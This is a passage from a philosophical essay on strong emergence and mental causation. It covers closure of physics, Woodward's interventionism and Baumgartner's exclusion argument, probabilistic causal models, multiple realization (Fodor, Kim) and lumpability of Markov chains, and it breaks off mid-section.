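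Prosser (2012), in *Emergent Causation*, accepts that emergence is incompatible with closure but argues that closure can fail even if no base-level law is violated. For comparison, a magnet that lifts a nail does not break the law of gravitation, because that law covers only gravitational forces. Similarly, the laws about particles could all hold while thirst contributes something they don't cover. Prosser's own examples are invented. In one, an object's colour does not follow from the colours of its atomic parts, and one can interact with the object without interacting with those parts.

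So strong emergence need not contradict physics, but it does make a claim about what experiments would find.

### The collapse objection

Suppose N1 gives rise to a thirst with a new power to move the arm. Then N1 has the power to produce something that moves the arm, so it seems that N1 could move the arm all along. The same goes for the particles in N1. The supposedly new power then belongs to the basis, and physics was closed after all, although physicists had an incomplete list of what particles can do.

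Broad noticed in 1925 that emergence can be described in two ways. One can say that silver has innumerable "latent" properties, each of which appears only in the presence of a particular element, or that silver has only its familiar properties and there are extra laws of combination. He thought the choice mattered little. Sydney Shoemaker later used the language of latency to distinguish the "micro-manifest" powers that particles show anywhere from the "micro-latent" powers that they show only in certain structures.

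Some emergentists reply that being able to produce something with a power is different from having the power. A woman may give birth to a future pilot without being able to fly a plane. This reply works well for O'Connor and Wong, on whose account thirst comes after its neural causes, but less well for Broad. On his view, N1 and the thirst are present at the same instant, so it is harder to say which of them is exercising the power.

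Wilson's relative notion of novelty does better, because even if the power belongs to the particles, they do not have it through gravity, electromagnetism or the nuclear interactions. A physicist who considered only those would still mispredict the arm's path. But once physicists add the new interaction to the list of known interactions, the power is no longer new relative to that list, just as nobody now calls radioactive decay emergent. An emergentist would have to add that the interaction operates only in systems above a certain complexity.

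O'Connor and Wong also appeal to possible cases that involve chance. In one, N1 produces thirst only half the time, and brains with and without the thirst match in every microphysical respect for the next second. The woman then reaches for the glass only if she was thirsty. Latent dispositions of her particles cannot explain the difference, because the particles and their dispositions were the same in both cases throughout that second. Explaining it without the thirst would require the earlier chance event to act directly across a gap in time. Nobody has observed anything like this, but the case is coherent, and in it the new power does not collapse into dispositions of the particles.

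Even where the objection succeeds, the emergent state may be an addition to the world. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes particles with an essential property that causes consciousness whenever enough of them are arranged in the right way. Consciousness would then follow from the particles with metaphysical necessity, but it would be something additional to them, as an effect is to its cause. Those who define strong emergence by its merely nomological necessity would, awkwardly, have to classify such consciousness as weakly emergent.

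The collapse objection matters most for whether the thirst is a cause. If the particles had the power all along, they moved the arm, and closure is true if "physical" includes dispositions that no experiment outside a brain could reveal. But the arm would take the same path either way, and that path would still differ from the one a physicist would calculate from the known forces.

### The evidence for closure

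The conservation of energy is the most familiar argument against new forces, but, as nineteenth-century believers in mental forces saw, a new force can conserve energy too. Suppose that the configurational force comes from a potential energy U that depends on how the particles are arranged:

$$F_i^{\text{conf}} = -\nabla_i\,U(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

The total energy, including U, stays constant as long as the formula for U does not change over time. As the particles move into N1, energy goes into U or comes out of it, and the reverse happens as they leave, much as a spring stores and returns energy. Thirst would violate conservation only if it supplied energy from nowhere.

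In his history of the closure thesis, Papineau argues that physiology eventually did more to persuade scientists. Hermann von Helmholtz, who helped establish the conservation of energy in 1847, had trained in medicine and wanted to rid biology of vital forces. Over the following century, biochemists worked out how enzymes speed up reactions in cells. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the nerve impulse by the flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell membrane. Researchers traced many processes inside living things and found only forces that also act in nonliving matter. The strength of this argument depends on how small an effect they would have noticed.

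The physicist Sean Carroll gives a more general argument in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021). Physicists have a quantum field theory of the particles that make up people and of the forces among them. If an unknown particle could carry a noticeable influence between electrons and nuclei in a brain, the theory implies that colliding particles of those kinds could create it, and accelerators should have found it by now. Anything they have missed must interact too weakly, last too briefly or act over too short a distance to matter. Experiments with sensitive balances exclude new long-range forces strong enough to matter in everyday life.

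A strong emergentist can accept these results and reply that colliders test particles a few at a time, whereas a configurational force acts only among many. Field theories of this type do put a limit on such forces. Let E be the typical energy of the particles and Λ the energy up to which experiments have tested the theory. By a standard estimate, each additional electron that must take part in an interaction multiplies its strength by about

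$$(E/\Lambda)^3$$

For electrons in the atoms of a brain, E is at most about 10⁴ electronvolts and Λ is around 10¹², so the factor is about 10⁻²⁴. An interaction that needed a thousand electrons at once would be far too weak to detect, let alone move an arm.

The estimate assumes that interactions are local and that large systems obey the same theory as small ones. Strong emergentists can deny both assumptions, but then they have to say that a theory with an excellent experimental record breaks down inside certain organisms, not just that it is missing a force.

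According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nancy Cartwright argues that fundamental laws hold only in small systems carefully shielded from outside influences, so success there gives little reason to think that the same laws determine everything else. This is a fair warning about extrapolation, but it underrates how well the laws work outside such systems. Magnetic resonance spectroscopy identifies molecules in living, waking brains from the frequencies at which their nuclei respond to a magnetic field. Those frequencies match those measured in a test tube to within a fraction of a part per million.

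Quantum entanglement also gives emergentists some support, because the state of an entangled pair of particles does not follow from the states of the particles taken separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not count this as a new power, because it concerns only the values of features, such as spin, that the particles have anyway. But entanglement does undermine the conviction that a whole's properties must always follow from those of its parts.

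### One Hamiltonian, two substances

Chemistry has meanwhile returned as a disputed case. Acetone and propionaldehyde, a pair that Broad himself mentioned, both have molecules of three carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. The atoms connect differently, and the two substances behave differently. In quantum mechanics, the starting point for describing a molecule is its Hamiltonian, the expression for its total energy:

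$$H = T_{\text{n}} + T_{\text{e}} + V_{\text{nn}} + V_{\text{ee}} + V_{\text{ne}}$$

The T terms are the energies of motion of the nuclei (n) and electrons (e), and the V terms are the electrical energies among them. H does not specify which atom is next to which. Both molecules have the same nuclei and electrons, so they have the same H. Scerri (2024), in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry’s Views on Molecular Structure*, points out that calculations from H alone would therefore give them the same energies and dipole moment.

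Chemists get different answers because they first fix the nuclei in a particular arrangement and then calculate what the electrons do. This method, the Born–Oppenheimer approximation, works well because nuclei are thousands of times heavier than electrons. The philosopher Robin Hendry objects that it assumes the structure instead of deriving it. He argues that structure may not follow from H and that, once present, it governs how the electrons and nuclei behave. That would be downward causation, and closure would fail even in ordinary substances such as nail-polish remover.

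Hendry's critics look for the missing structure elsewhere in physics. H describes an isolated molecule, whereas real molecules constantly collide and exchange radiation. Scerri suggested in 2012 that these interactions may help determine the structure, although the details of his proposal depend on a particular interpretation of quantum mechanics.

Alexander Franklin and Vanessa Seifert (2020) connect the puzzle to the measurement problem, the general question of why people observe definite outcomes when the equations describe a combination of several. Some molecules, for example, have left-handed and right-handed forms. The lowest-energy state combines the two, yet chemists always find one or the other. In *The Strong Emergence of Molecular Structure*, Seifert argues that Hendry's account is coherent only if a molecule's structure affects the molecule's parts at a later time, and that it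 then faces three unmet challenges.

Hendry is right that nobody has derived the structure of acetone from H alone. But if one uses H to calculate the energy of every possible arrangement of the nuclei, acetone and propionaldehyde appear as two separate minima. So the physics indicates which structures are stable, and the history of a sample explains which of them it has.

Hendry can answer that the landscape already treats the nuclei as having definite positions, which they lack in the full quantum description. That is true, but the same difficulty arises for a single electron. This difficulty is a reason to think quantum mechanics is incomplete or poorly understood, but only a weak reason to think molecules have fundamental powers of their own.

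### What an observation would look like

To find a strongly emergent power, researchers would compare how particles actually move with how the known forces should move them. A mismatch in the woman's brain could come from an overlooked synapse or a mistake in the model, so they would need one that accompanies thirst however it is realized. For example, ions might deviate from their predicted paths in N1, N2 and N3, even though different cells are active in each. The same cells would also have to behave as predicted in a dish under the same local voltages and chemical conditions.

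Nobody can make this comparison for a whole brain. A single cell contains something like a hundred trillion atoms, far too many for a calculation from quantum mechanics. The existing tests are much narrower:

| System | What researchers compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen molecule | Calculated and measured energy of the bond | About one part in a billion |
| Molecules in a waking brain | Magnetic resonance frequencies in the brain and in a test tube | A fraction of a part per million |
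| Nerve cell in a slice of rat cortex | Timing of impulses when the same current is repeated | About a millisecond |
| Living dog | Energy from food and heat given off over several weeks | About half a per cent |
| Waking human brain | Calculated and actual paths of its particles | No test |

Max Rubner's experiment on dogs in the 1890s helped to show that animals obey the conservation of energy, but it was too imprecise to rule out small violations. A resting person gives off about 100 watts, so a discrepancy of half a per cent would be half a watt. Opening an ion channel in a nerve cell takes roughly 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so half a watt could open about five billion billion channels every second. Such an experiment would not detect an unknown influence on a few thousand of them, even if that influence did not conserve energy.

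The slices of cortex provide a more sensitive test. Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski (1995) repeatedly sent the same fluctuating current into individual cells, and the impulses came at nearly the same moments each time. Unknown influences can therefore have little effect on when an isolated cell fires. But a force that depends on the organization of a whole brain, such as that of a thirsty animal, might not appear in a slice.

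The best tests thus concern the simplest systems, while strong emergentists expect new powers in the most complex ones. This protects their view from direct refutation, but their earlier examples have held up poorly. Mill and Broad took chemical compounds as their leading examples, and physicists have since done the calculation for hydrogen that emergentists had thought might be impossible. Living bodies came next, and biochemists and physiologists have found familiar forces in the cell wherever they have managed to trace the mechanism. The main candidate now is conscious experience.

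## Can a higher-level state be changed separately from its physical basis?

People who accept closure don't expect any particle to leave its predicted path, so they need a different test of whether thirst is a cause, and experimenters already have one. To test whether thirst makes people drink, a physiologist can drip a strong salt solution into a volunteer's vein, which brings on thirst, and see whether the volunteer drinks. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward based an account of causation on this practice. He holds that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y.

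Some non-reductive physicalists hoped that such experiments could answer Kim with evidence instead of metaphysics. Lawrence Shapiro proposed a test, which Baumgartner describes in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* (2013). The experimenter would keep every common cause of the thirst and the reaching fixed, change the thirst, and see whether the reaching changes. But Baumgartner had already found that this test is impossible under Woodward's definitions.

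### What counts as an intervention

In Woodward's account, causes and effects are variables. Let T be 1 if the woman is thirsty and 0 if she isn't, and let R be 1 if she reaches. Let N be the state of her brain, which can be N1, N2 or N3, each of which realizes thirst, or N0, which doesn't. Within a chosen set of variables, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if, for some values,

$$P(Y\mid do(x),do(z))\neq P(Y\mid do(x'),do(z))$$

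Here z gives the values of all the other variables in the set, and "do" means setting a variable's value from outside. X is a cause of Y without qualification if it causes Y, directly or through a chain, in at least one suitable set.

Not every interference is an intervention. Baumgartner, in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism* (2009), quotes Woodward's four conditions on a variable I that intervenes on X with respect to Y:

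| Condition | In symbols | For the salt drip |
|---|---|---|
| I causes X | I → X | The drip makes her thirsty |
| At some settings, I alone determines X | X = g(I) | While the drip runs, it no longer matters whether she has walked in the sun |
| I affects Y only through X | Every path I → … → Y contains X | The needle doesn't make her arm jerk |
| I is independent of any cause Z of Y that bypasses X | I ⊥ Z | The physiologist doesn't save the drip for days when a glass is within reach |

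The last two conditions guard against attributing to X an effect that something else caused. Vera Hoffmann-Kolss gives an example in a chapter of Robertson and Wilson's *Levels of Explanation* (2024). Suppose people with headaches take a useless pill with a large glass of water, and the water relieves their headaches. A researcher who doesn't account for the water will conclude that the pill works.

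An intervention doesn't have to be a human action, so a heatwave could qualify. Woodward defines the conditions in terms of causes, so he has not reduced causation to anything else. That doesn't matter here, because the question is only whether thirst can meet the conditions.

### Why thirst seems to fail

Baumgartner's argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that T causes R. Then some possible intervention I on T changes R.
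2. I changes T.
3. T cannot change unless N changes. (Supervenience.)
4. So I changes N too.
5. N causes R by a route that bypasses T, because N realizes the thirst and doesn't cause it.
6. So I is not independent of N, and it breaks the fourth condition.
7. So I is not an intervention on T after all, which contradicts step 1. T does not cause R.

On this argument, Woodward's theory excludes the higher-level causes it was supposed to protect. The argument also has weaker premises than Kim's. It requires only that N be a cause of R, not a sufficient one, so rejecting closure does not block it. It also has no premise against overdetermination, which Woodward's theory allows. Suppose that neuron A makes neurons B and C fire, and that either of them is enough to fire D. Every firing of D then has two sufficient causes, and both count as causes under the theory because an experimenter could silence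 one and switch the other on and off. Thirst doesn't count as a cause of R because nobody can change it separately from its physical basis, not because R would have too many causes.

Leaving N out of the chosen set doesn't help, since the conditions on interventions cover all causes of R, whether or not they are in the set. Without this rule, we could avoid any confounder by leaving it out of the set. Stern and Eva (2020), in *Antireductionist Interventionism*, give the example of ice cream and suntan lotion, whose sales rise and fall together because of the weather. In a set without the weather, one would seem to cause the other.

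Baumgartner doesn't conclude that thirst has no effects. In the later paper, he grants that it doesn't seem possible to settle whether thirst has effects by definitions alone, so a theory that settles it that way is probably flawed.

### Woodward's amendment

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replied that exclusion arguments hold the wrong things fixed. In the version he published in 2015, an intervention on T also sets N to a value that fits T's new value. The last two conditions still apply to other causes of R, but not to variables related to T by supervenience or definition. The salt drip therefore qualifies as an intervention on T, even though it changes the woman's brain. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, still argues that a realizer is not a confounder.

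Ordinary research supports him. Hoffmann-Kolss uses the example of whether more than 70 millimetres of rain a month in summer helps a certain plant grow. Nobody would ask a botanist to change whether rainfall exceeded 70 millimetres while keeping the exact amount the same.

Weslake adds that the original demand would leave no causes at all, because for any variable one can define another that fixes it. For example, one could define a variable that records both the woman's brain state and the colour of her shoes. N can't change while that variable stays the same, so N, like T, would have no effects.

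Baumgartner replies in *The Inherent Empirical Underdetermination of Mental Causation* (2018) that if the mental supervenes on the physical without being reducible to it, there can be no evidence for its causal efficacy. Under the amendment, every possible experiment on thirst changes T and N together, so if R then changes, the cause may be N alone, T alone, or both. When he presented the paper at Stockholm University's *Joint Stockholm/Uppsala Seminar in the Phil. of Science* (2017), he called mental causation "a modelling choice" that one has to make on metaphysical or pragmatic grounds.

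The rejoinder does show that experiments cannot refute epiphenomenalism. It is less damaging to Woodward, for whom "thirst causes reaching" means only that interventions on thirst change reaching. Someone who accepts that such interventions change reaching, but still calls thirst an epiphenomenon, must mean something more by "cause". The rejoinder also applies to the rain example. No experiment could show that the plant grew because more than 70 millimetres fell rather than because exactly 83 did, but this is not a problem for botanists.

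### Which variables to exempt

Woodward's exemption is too broad. Hoffmann-Kolss shows that almost any variable belongs to some supervenience base of almost any other. In the example of the useless pill, let S be 1 if a person takes both the pill and the water or neither, and 0 otherwise. Taking the pill supervenes on S and the water together, though on neither alone, because anyone who knows both can work out whether the person took the pill. The water is therefore part of a supervenience base, so the exemption allows the researcher not to control for it, and the useless pill is counted as a cure.

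One could ban contrived variables like S, but Hoffmann-Kolss constructs others that the obvious bans don't exclude. The theory of causation seems to lack the distinction between supervenience and realization. N1 makes the woman thirsty, whereas S and the water don't make it the case that anyone takes a pill. Hoffmann-Kolss suggests expressing this difference in terms of grounding, the relation in which one fact holds because of another, or else allowing only reasonably natural variables. Both options require the theory of causation to use ideas from metaphysics.

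Weslake repairs the account without a list of exemptions by letting variables share a causal model only if every combination of their values is metaphysically possible. N1 without thirst is impossible, so N and T can't share a model. He then applies the last two conditions only within models that contain I, T and R, which therefore exclude N. This restriction doesn't help the case for the pill, because people can take it without water.

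The second step is essential because, as Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) show in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, keeping T and N in separate models is not enough. If I causes T in one legitimate model, replacing T with N gives another legitimate model in which I causes N. The same replacement shows that N causes R. So I still affects R by a second route, through N, and fails the original conditions even though no model contains both T and N.

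On Weslake's version, as on Bennett's test, dualists who accept closure are still in trouble, because for them N and T can share a model and they have to control for N. The drawback is also similar. Hoffmann-Kolss points out that a pendulum's length L fixes its period by the law

$$\text{period}=2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$$

If laws of nature were metaphysically necessary, length and period could not appear in the same model, and length could not cause period. Weslake must therefore deny that laws are metaphysically necessary, and philosophers who think that properties have their laws essentially will disagree.

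Weslake himself points out another weakness. The woman wants water, and perhaps what makes her desire a desire for water depends partly on her surroundings, such as what has always come out of her taps. If so, her brain state alone doesn't determine her desire, and one model can include both. If we change the desire by changing her surroundings while holding her brain fixed, her arm moves as before. If we change the desire while holding her surroundings fixed, her brain changes, and the movement may change too. The desire counts as a cause because it needs to make a difference in only one model.

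But the same reasoning works for a pocket calculator. The meaning of its internal states depends on its circuits and on how people interpret them. If we hold the interpretation fixed and change the meaning, the circuits change and so does the display. The meaning would then be a cause of what the display shows, which Weslake considers plainly false. He concludes that interventionists still have to explain how minds differ from calculators.

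### The argument from probabilities

In 2017 Alexander Gebharter gave a version of the exclusion argument using causal Bayesian networks, which combine graphs of arrows with probabilities. Stern and Eva reconstruct it with two rules. Under the Markov condition, a variable is independent of everything except its own effects once the values of its direct causes are given. Under the minimality condition, deleting any arrow from the graph would violate the Markov condition. Gebharter lets arrows stand for supervenience as well as causation, so the graph has an arrow from N to T.

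Suppose that the woman's brain is in one of three states, with these invented probabilities:

| Brain state | Probability of the state | Probability of reaching | The same, if she is thirsty | The same, if she is not thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | no such case |
| N2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | no such case |
| N0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | no such case | 0.1 |

Overall, she reaches with probability 0.9 when she is thirsty and 0.1 when she isn't. But once we know that she is in N1, learning that she is thirsty adds nothing:

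$$P(R\mid N_1,T)=P(R\mid N_1)=0.9$$

If there is an arrow from N to R, an arrow from T to R is unnecessary, so minimality rules it out. As Stern and Eva note, the argument doesn't need closure, since N1 here makes reaching likely but not certain.

This proves little about whether thirst is a cause, because thirst can't vary within a row of the table and so can't make a difference there. Once we know that she is thirsty, it also makes no difference whether she is in N1 or N2, so the chain N → T → R fits the numbers just as well. In that graph, the direct arrow from N to R is superfluous. We can conclude that thirst is the superfluous cause only if we assume the arrow from N to R at the start.

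Gebharter and Sekatskaya respond by filling the empty cells. They propose that supervenience might be probabilistic, so that a brain state makes some mental states more likely than others without settling which one occurs. In their model, a given mental state has a probability of 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0, depending on which of four physical states is present. If thirst accompanied N1 half the time, someone could in principle remove the thirst without changing N1, and Baumgartner's third step would fail.

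Gebharter and Sekatskaya compare this with causation, which philosophers up to the eighteenth century took to be strict and many now accept as probabilistic. On this view, though, two people in exactly the same physical state could differ in whether they were thirsty, which most physicalists would refuse to accept. The view also does little to show that thirst makes the woman reach for her glass. If N1 is sufficient for the movement, removing the thirst changes nothing, and if removing it does change something, closure is false. They acknowledge this and suggest that a defender of closure could say that mental states cause only mental effects. Thirst could then cause a decision to drink but not the movement of an arm.

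Ohmura and Kuniyoshi look for a different kind of higher-level cause in systems that correct their own errors. For them, the cause is a change in the equations that the system adjusts itself to satisfy, much like a new setting on a thermostat. They argue that one can make this change without altering the lower-level dynamics. The laws that govern the parts do stay the same, but Baumgartner's argument concerns states, and changing a thermostat's setting changes its physical state.

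Stern and Eva answer Gebharter without changing supervenience. They say he has shown only that thirst is not a cause in the set {N, T, R}, and that a cause need not appear as one in every set of variables. For example, birth-control pills can promote thrombosis directly while also reducing the risk by preventing pregnancy, which itself promotes thrombosis. If the two effects cancelled exactly, a causal graph of only the pill and thrombosis would have no arrow between them, although the pill is a cause of thrombosis.

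For thirst, Stern and Eva choose the set {T, R}, which does contain an arrow. The comparison with the pill is imperfect, because the pill's influence appears when a variable is added, while thirst's appears when one is removed. Removing the weather is also what made ice cream look like a cause of suntan lotion sales. Stern and Eva reply that the usual rule forbids leaving out only common causes, and N does not cause T. Their opponent can extend the rule to anything on which both T and R depend, whether by causation or by supervenience, and this excludes thirst again. Stern and Eva don't claim to have refuted someone who wants this stricter rule and is willing to revise the sciences to fit it.

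### Total cholesterol

There is a better reason to look at realizers, and it comes from medicine. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines (2004) discussed total cholesterol, the sum of a high-density kind (H), which in their example protects against heart disease, and a low-density kind (L), which promotes it. Suppose that a patient's risk of heart disease, in per cent, is

$$10+0.1\,(L-H)$$

The patient has a total of 200, and a doctor raises it to 220:

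| How the total rises | H | L | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 80 | 120 | 200 | 14% |
| Only L rises | 80 | 140 | 220 | 16% |
| Both rise equally | 90 | 130 | 220 | 14% |
| Only H rises | 100 | 120 | 220 | 12% |

Raising total cholesterol is not a well-defined intervention, because its effect on the risk of heart disease depends on which component rises. Total cholesterol may still be a useful warning sign if people with high totals mostly have a lot of low-density cholesterol.

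Thirst does, at least with the probabilities given above. Whichever realizer the drip produces, the woman reaches with probability 0.9. Stern and Eva turn this contrast into a weaker rule, on which one may leave out the basis of a higher-level variable if

$$P(R\mid T,N)=P(R\mid T)$$

for every realizer N of that value of T. List and Menzies had a similar idea when they asked whether an effect would survive a change of realizer. The rule allows {T, R} but not a set with only total cholesterol and heart disease, so one can take the cholesterol problem seriously without concluding that every higher-level state is idle.

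Whether a variable passes the test depends on which effect is being considered. "Jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Stern and Eva suggest that the difference matters for predicting whether a stone will scratch a steel nail, but not for predicting its price in a market where nobody can tell the two apart. Likewise, thirst has a definite effect on reaching but no definite effect on an electrode that responds only to N1. Wilson's subset account separates these two effects in the same way.

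Exact equality is a demanding requirement. Economists say that productivity affects growth, but productivity depends on hours worked and the value of what people produce, which probably affect growth in other ways too. Stern and Eva admit that a strict rule would rule out many such claims. They suggest that some violations may be worse than others, which seems right. If the woman reached with probability 0.95 in N1 and 0.825 in N2, making her thirsty would raise the probability by 0.85 or 0.725, depending on the realizer. The size of the effect would be slightly indefinite, whereas for total cholesterol even the direction of the effect is undetermined.

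### What would settle it

No experiment can decide whether N is a confounder, because none can change T without changing N. The best available test is which rule about what to hold fixed gives the right answers in undisputed cases. Holding every supervenience base fixed implies that heavy rain doesn't help plants, while exempting every base implies that useless pills work. Exempting only realizers avoids both errors, as does Weslake's restriction, and both rules allow thirst to be a cause. The calculator case shows that Weslake's restriction, at least, still counts too many things as causes. An epiphenomenalist who wants to deny that thirst is a cause needs a rule that doesn't also imply that rain isn't one.

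Experiments can, however, show whether thirst is more like the woman's thirst in the table or more like total cholesterol. Salty blood draws water out of cells, while bleeding reduces blood volume, and the body detects these changes differently. Both make an animal thirsty, but blood loss also makes it want salt. So making the woman thirsty may have a definite effect on whether she reaches for a drink, while the effect on whether she chooses water or broth may depend on how she was made thirsty.

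## Why there are laws above physics

Making the woman thirsty has a definite effect on her reaching only if N1, N2 and N3 all make her reach with about the same probability. If the three states really differ, that agreement needs an explanation, as does every other law that covers physically different things.

Some laws above physics are easy to explain. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. Baking soda is sodium bicarbonate, the sour taste comes from hydrogen ions, and the bubbles are carbon dioxide. Each term in the cooks' law therefore matches one chemical kind, and the law follows from chemistry. Millikan (2021) uses this as her example of the simplest kind of reduction in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*.

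In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) argued that economics and psychology, unlike cookery, have laws of their own. His example is Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend that one and keep the other. Every payment is a physical event, but people can pay with strings of wampum (shell beads), with dollar bills or by signing a cheque. A physical description that covered all payments would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list joined by "or". It would also have to cover every form of money that people could have used, since Gresham's law is supposed to hold for those too.

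Fodor doubts that such a list of alternatives could appear in a law of physics. It is a law that sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates, and a law that friction causes heat. It follows that whenever there is sunlight on a green plant or friction, there is carbohydrate production or heat, but Fodor denies that this is a law.

His alternative to reduction lets each realizer follow its own physical law. Suppose that S₁ brings about S₂ in economics or psychology, and that the P's realize S₁ while the starred P's realize S₂:

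$$S_1\to S_2 \qquad\text{because}\qquad P_1\to P_1^{*},\quad P_2\to P_2^{*},\ \dots,\ P_n\to P_n^{*}$$

This arrangement also explains why psychological laws have exceptions. If another state, N4, made the woman thirsty but paralysed her arm, she would not reach, even though no law of physics had failed. Psychologists could remove the exception by counting each realizer as a separate kind of thirst, but then they would have no generalization about thirst left.

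### Jade

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Kim (1992) accepts that mental states have many realizers and argues that this creates a problem for psychology. He compares pain to jade, which can be either of two minerals, jadeite or nephrite. If geologists recorded millions of green samples of jade and then discovered that every one was jadeite, they would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite. A genuine law is projectible, meaning that each instance gives some reason to expect the next one to be the same. "Jade is green" is not projectible because it is really two laws, one about jadeite and one about nephrite.

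Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, explains the problem with a medical example. Suppose ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Each of them also fits the description "has arthritis or lupus". If their cases counted as evidence that ibuprofen helps everyone who fits that description, doctors would have evidence about lupus without examining any lupus patients.

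One could object that any kind splits in this way, since every emerald is either African or non-African. Kim replies that African and non-African emeralds are alike in the respects that matter, whereas jadeite and nephrite are not. He uses this distinction to pose a dilemma about thirst. If N1, N2 and N3 have different causal powers, then thirst is like jade, and we can learn nothing about people in N2 from experiments on people in N1. If the three states are alike enough to obey one law, psychologists could, it seems, identify thirst with whatever the states have in common, and reduction would succeed after all.

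Kim expects the physical differences between species to rule out a general science of pain. There would instead be one theory of human pain and another of reptilian pain, each reducible to the physiology of its own species. He compares this to mineralogy, which has no theory of jade and doesn't need one.

Fodor replied to Kim in 1997 that jade and pain differ. He argued that jade is just jadeite or nephrite, whereas pain has an endless list of possible realizers and is not identical to that list. Whether pain is projectible is then a question for experiments. This is reasonable as far as it goes, because biologists can test whether a result in rats holds in people without first settling the metaphysics. But Fodor admitted that he had no idea why there are laws at so many levels, which was what Kim had asked.

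Block offers an explanation. He points out that things can be alike for one purpose and unlike for another, so a property may be projectible for only some effects. He also thinks the laws of nature limit how anyone could build a thing that does a given job, and he calls this the Disney principle. In a Disney film a teacup can think and talk, but in the real world nothing with so little structure could do either. So things that think must have something in common, though it may be their organization rather than their material.

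### Selection

David Papineau suggests that selection explains why physically different states can have the same effect. Without some such explanation, he thinks, this would be an incredible coincidence. An animal that lost water and did not drink would die, so natural selection keeps brain mechanisms that lead to drinking, however they work, and removes the others. Learning and design have the same result. Some thermostats contain a strip of two metals and others contain an electronic sensor, but engineers have kept only designs that turn on the heating when a room gets cold.

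Millikan's own account of many such kinds is also historical. Their members are alike because people or organisms copied them from the same models, as a mint copies coins.

This largely answers Kim, because it explains why the realizers share one effect while differing in others. It also limits which laws we should expect. There is a law about what thermostats do in a cold room, but none about what they do at the bottom of the sea. Likewise, selection gives us a reason to expect N2 to make the woman drink, but no reason to expect it to affect the electrode at site 1.

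Selection can't be the only reason a higher level has laws of its own, though, because gases weren't selected and their temperatures still obey laws.

### When a group of states has its own law

John Kemeny and Laurie Snell worked out an exact condition for Markov chains, which are systems whose present state alone fixes the probabilities of the next one. Sort the states into groups A₁, A₂ and so on. The groups have a law of their own if, for any two states x and y in the same group Aᵢ and for every group Aⱼ,

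$$\sum_{z\in A_j} p(z\mid x)\;=\;\sum_{z\in A_j} p(z\mid y)$$

All the states in a group must have the same total probability of moving into any given group, a condition mathematicians call strong lumpability. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) presents the theorem that the grouped process is a Markov chain for every way of starting the system if and only if this condition holds.

Take a system with three states, a, b and c, and the groups A = {a, b} and B = {c}:

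| From | to a | to b | to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| b | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

States a and b behave differently, since neither ever turns into the other, but each moves to c with probability 0.5. So the groups obey a simple law in which A is followed by B half the time and B is always followed by A. Someone who knew only the current group could predict the next group as well as someone who knew the exact state.

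Now change one number, so that b moves to c with probability 0.9 and stays where it is with probability 0.1. The chance that A is followed by B then depends on how long the system has been in A:

| Time in A | Probability that the state is a | Probability that B comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Just arrived from c | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| One step longer | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Two steps longer | 0.96 | 0.52 |

A system that is still in A after several steps is probably in a, because it would most likely have left b by then. Over a long run, B still follows A about 64% of the time, so there is a statistical regularity. But an experimenter who puts the system into A will get B 50% of the time by using a and 90% of the time by using b. The effect of setting A, like the effect of setting total cholesterol, therefore depends on how it is done. Stern and Eva's rule for leaving out the realizers of thirst applies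 this same condition to a single effect.

Kemeny and Snell's example is the weather in the Land of Oz, which *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) also uses. Rain tends to follow rain and snow tends to follow snow, but a nice day follows either with probability one quarter. "Bad weather" therefore has a law of its own, even though rain and snow behave differently.

This weakens Kim's dilemma, because realizers can have different causal powers and still obey one law, provided that certain sums agree. In some systems, the sums agree because of symmetry. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* shows that a symmetry of the transition probabilities is enough to make a grouping lumpable.

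The Ehrenfest model of a gas shows how this works. A container has two connected chambers and n molecules. At each step, one molecule, picked at random, switches chambers with probability q. If z of the molecules are in the left chamber, then

$$P(z\to z-1)=q\,\frac{z}{n},\qquad P(z\to z+1)=q\,\frac{n-z}{n}$$

and otherwise z stays the same. With 40 molecules there are about a trillion possible arrangements but only 41 possible values of z, and the law for z needs nothing else. It holds because the molecules are interchangeable. Exchanging two of them changes the arrangement without changing any of the probabilities for z.

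Most groupings fail the test, and Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) describe lumpability as the exception in *Software in the natural world*. Some groupings that pass are uninteresting. Putting all the states into one group always passes, as Liu and Zhang (2026) note in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, but the resulting law is only that the system will always be in some state or other.

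### Levels with a memory

Lumpability requires the higher-level process to have no memory, but a useful higher-level description may need memory. To predict whether the woman will get up for more water, it may help to know how much she has already drunk as well as whether she is thirsty now. Rosas and colleagues therefore group histories instead of momentary states, putting two histories together if they give the same probabilities for everything that could happen next. These groups, with the probabilities of moving between them, form what they call an ε-machine, the smallest model that predicts the process as well as its history allows.

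Let X be the detailed process and Z the coarse one. The first test is whether knowing the detailed past improves predictions of the coarse future:

$$I(\text{past of }X;\ \text{future of }Z\mid \text{past of }Z)=0$$

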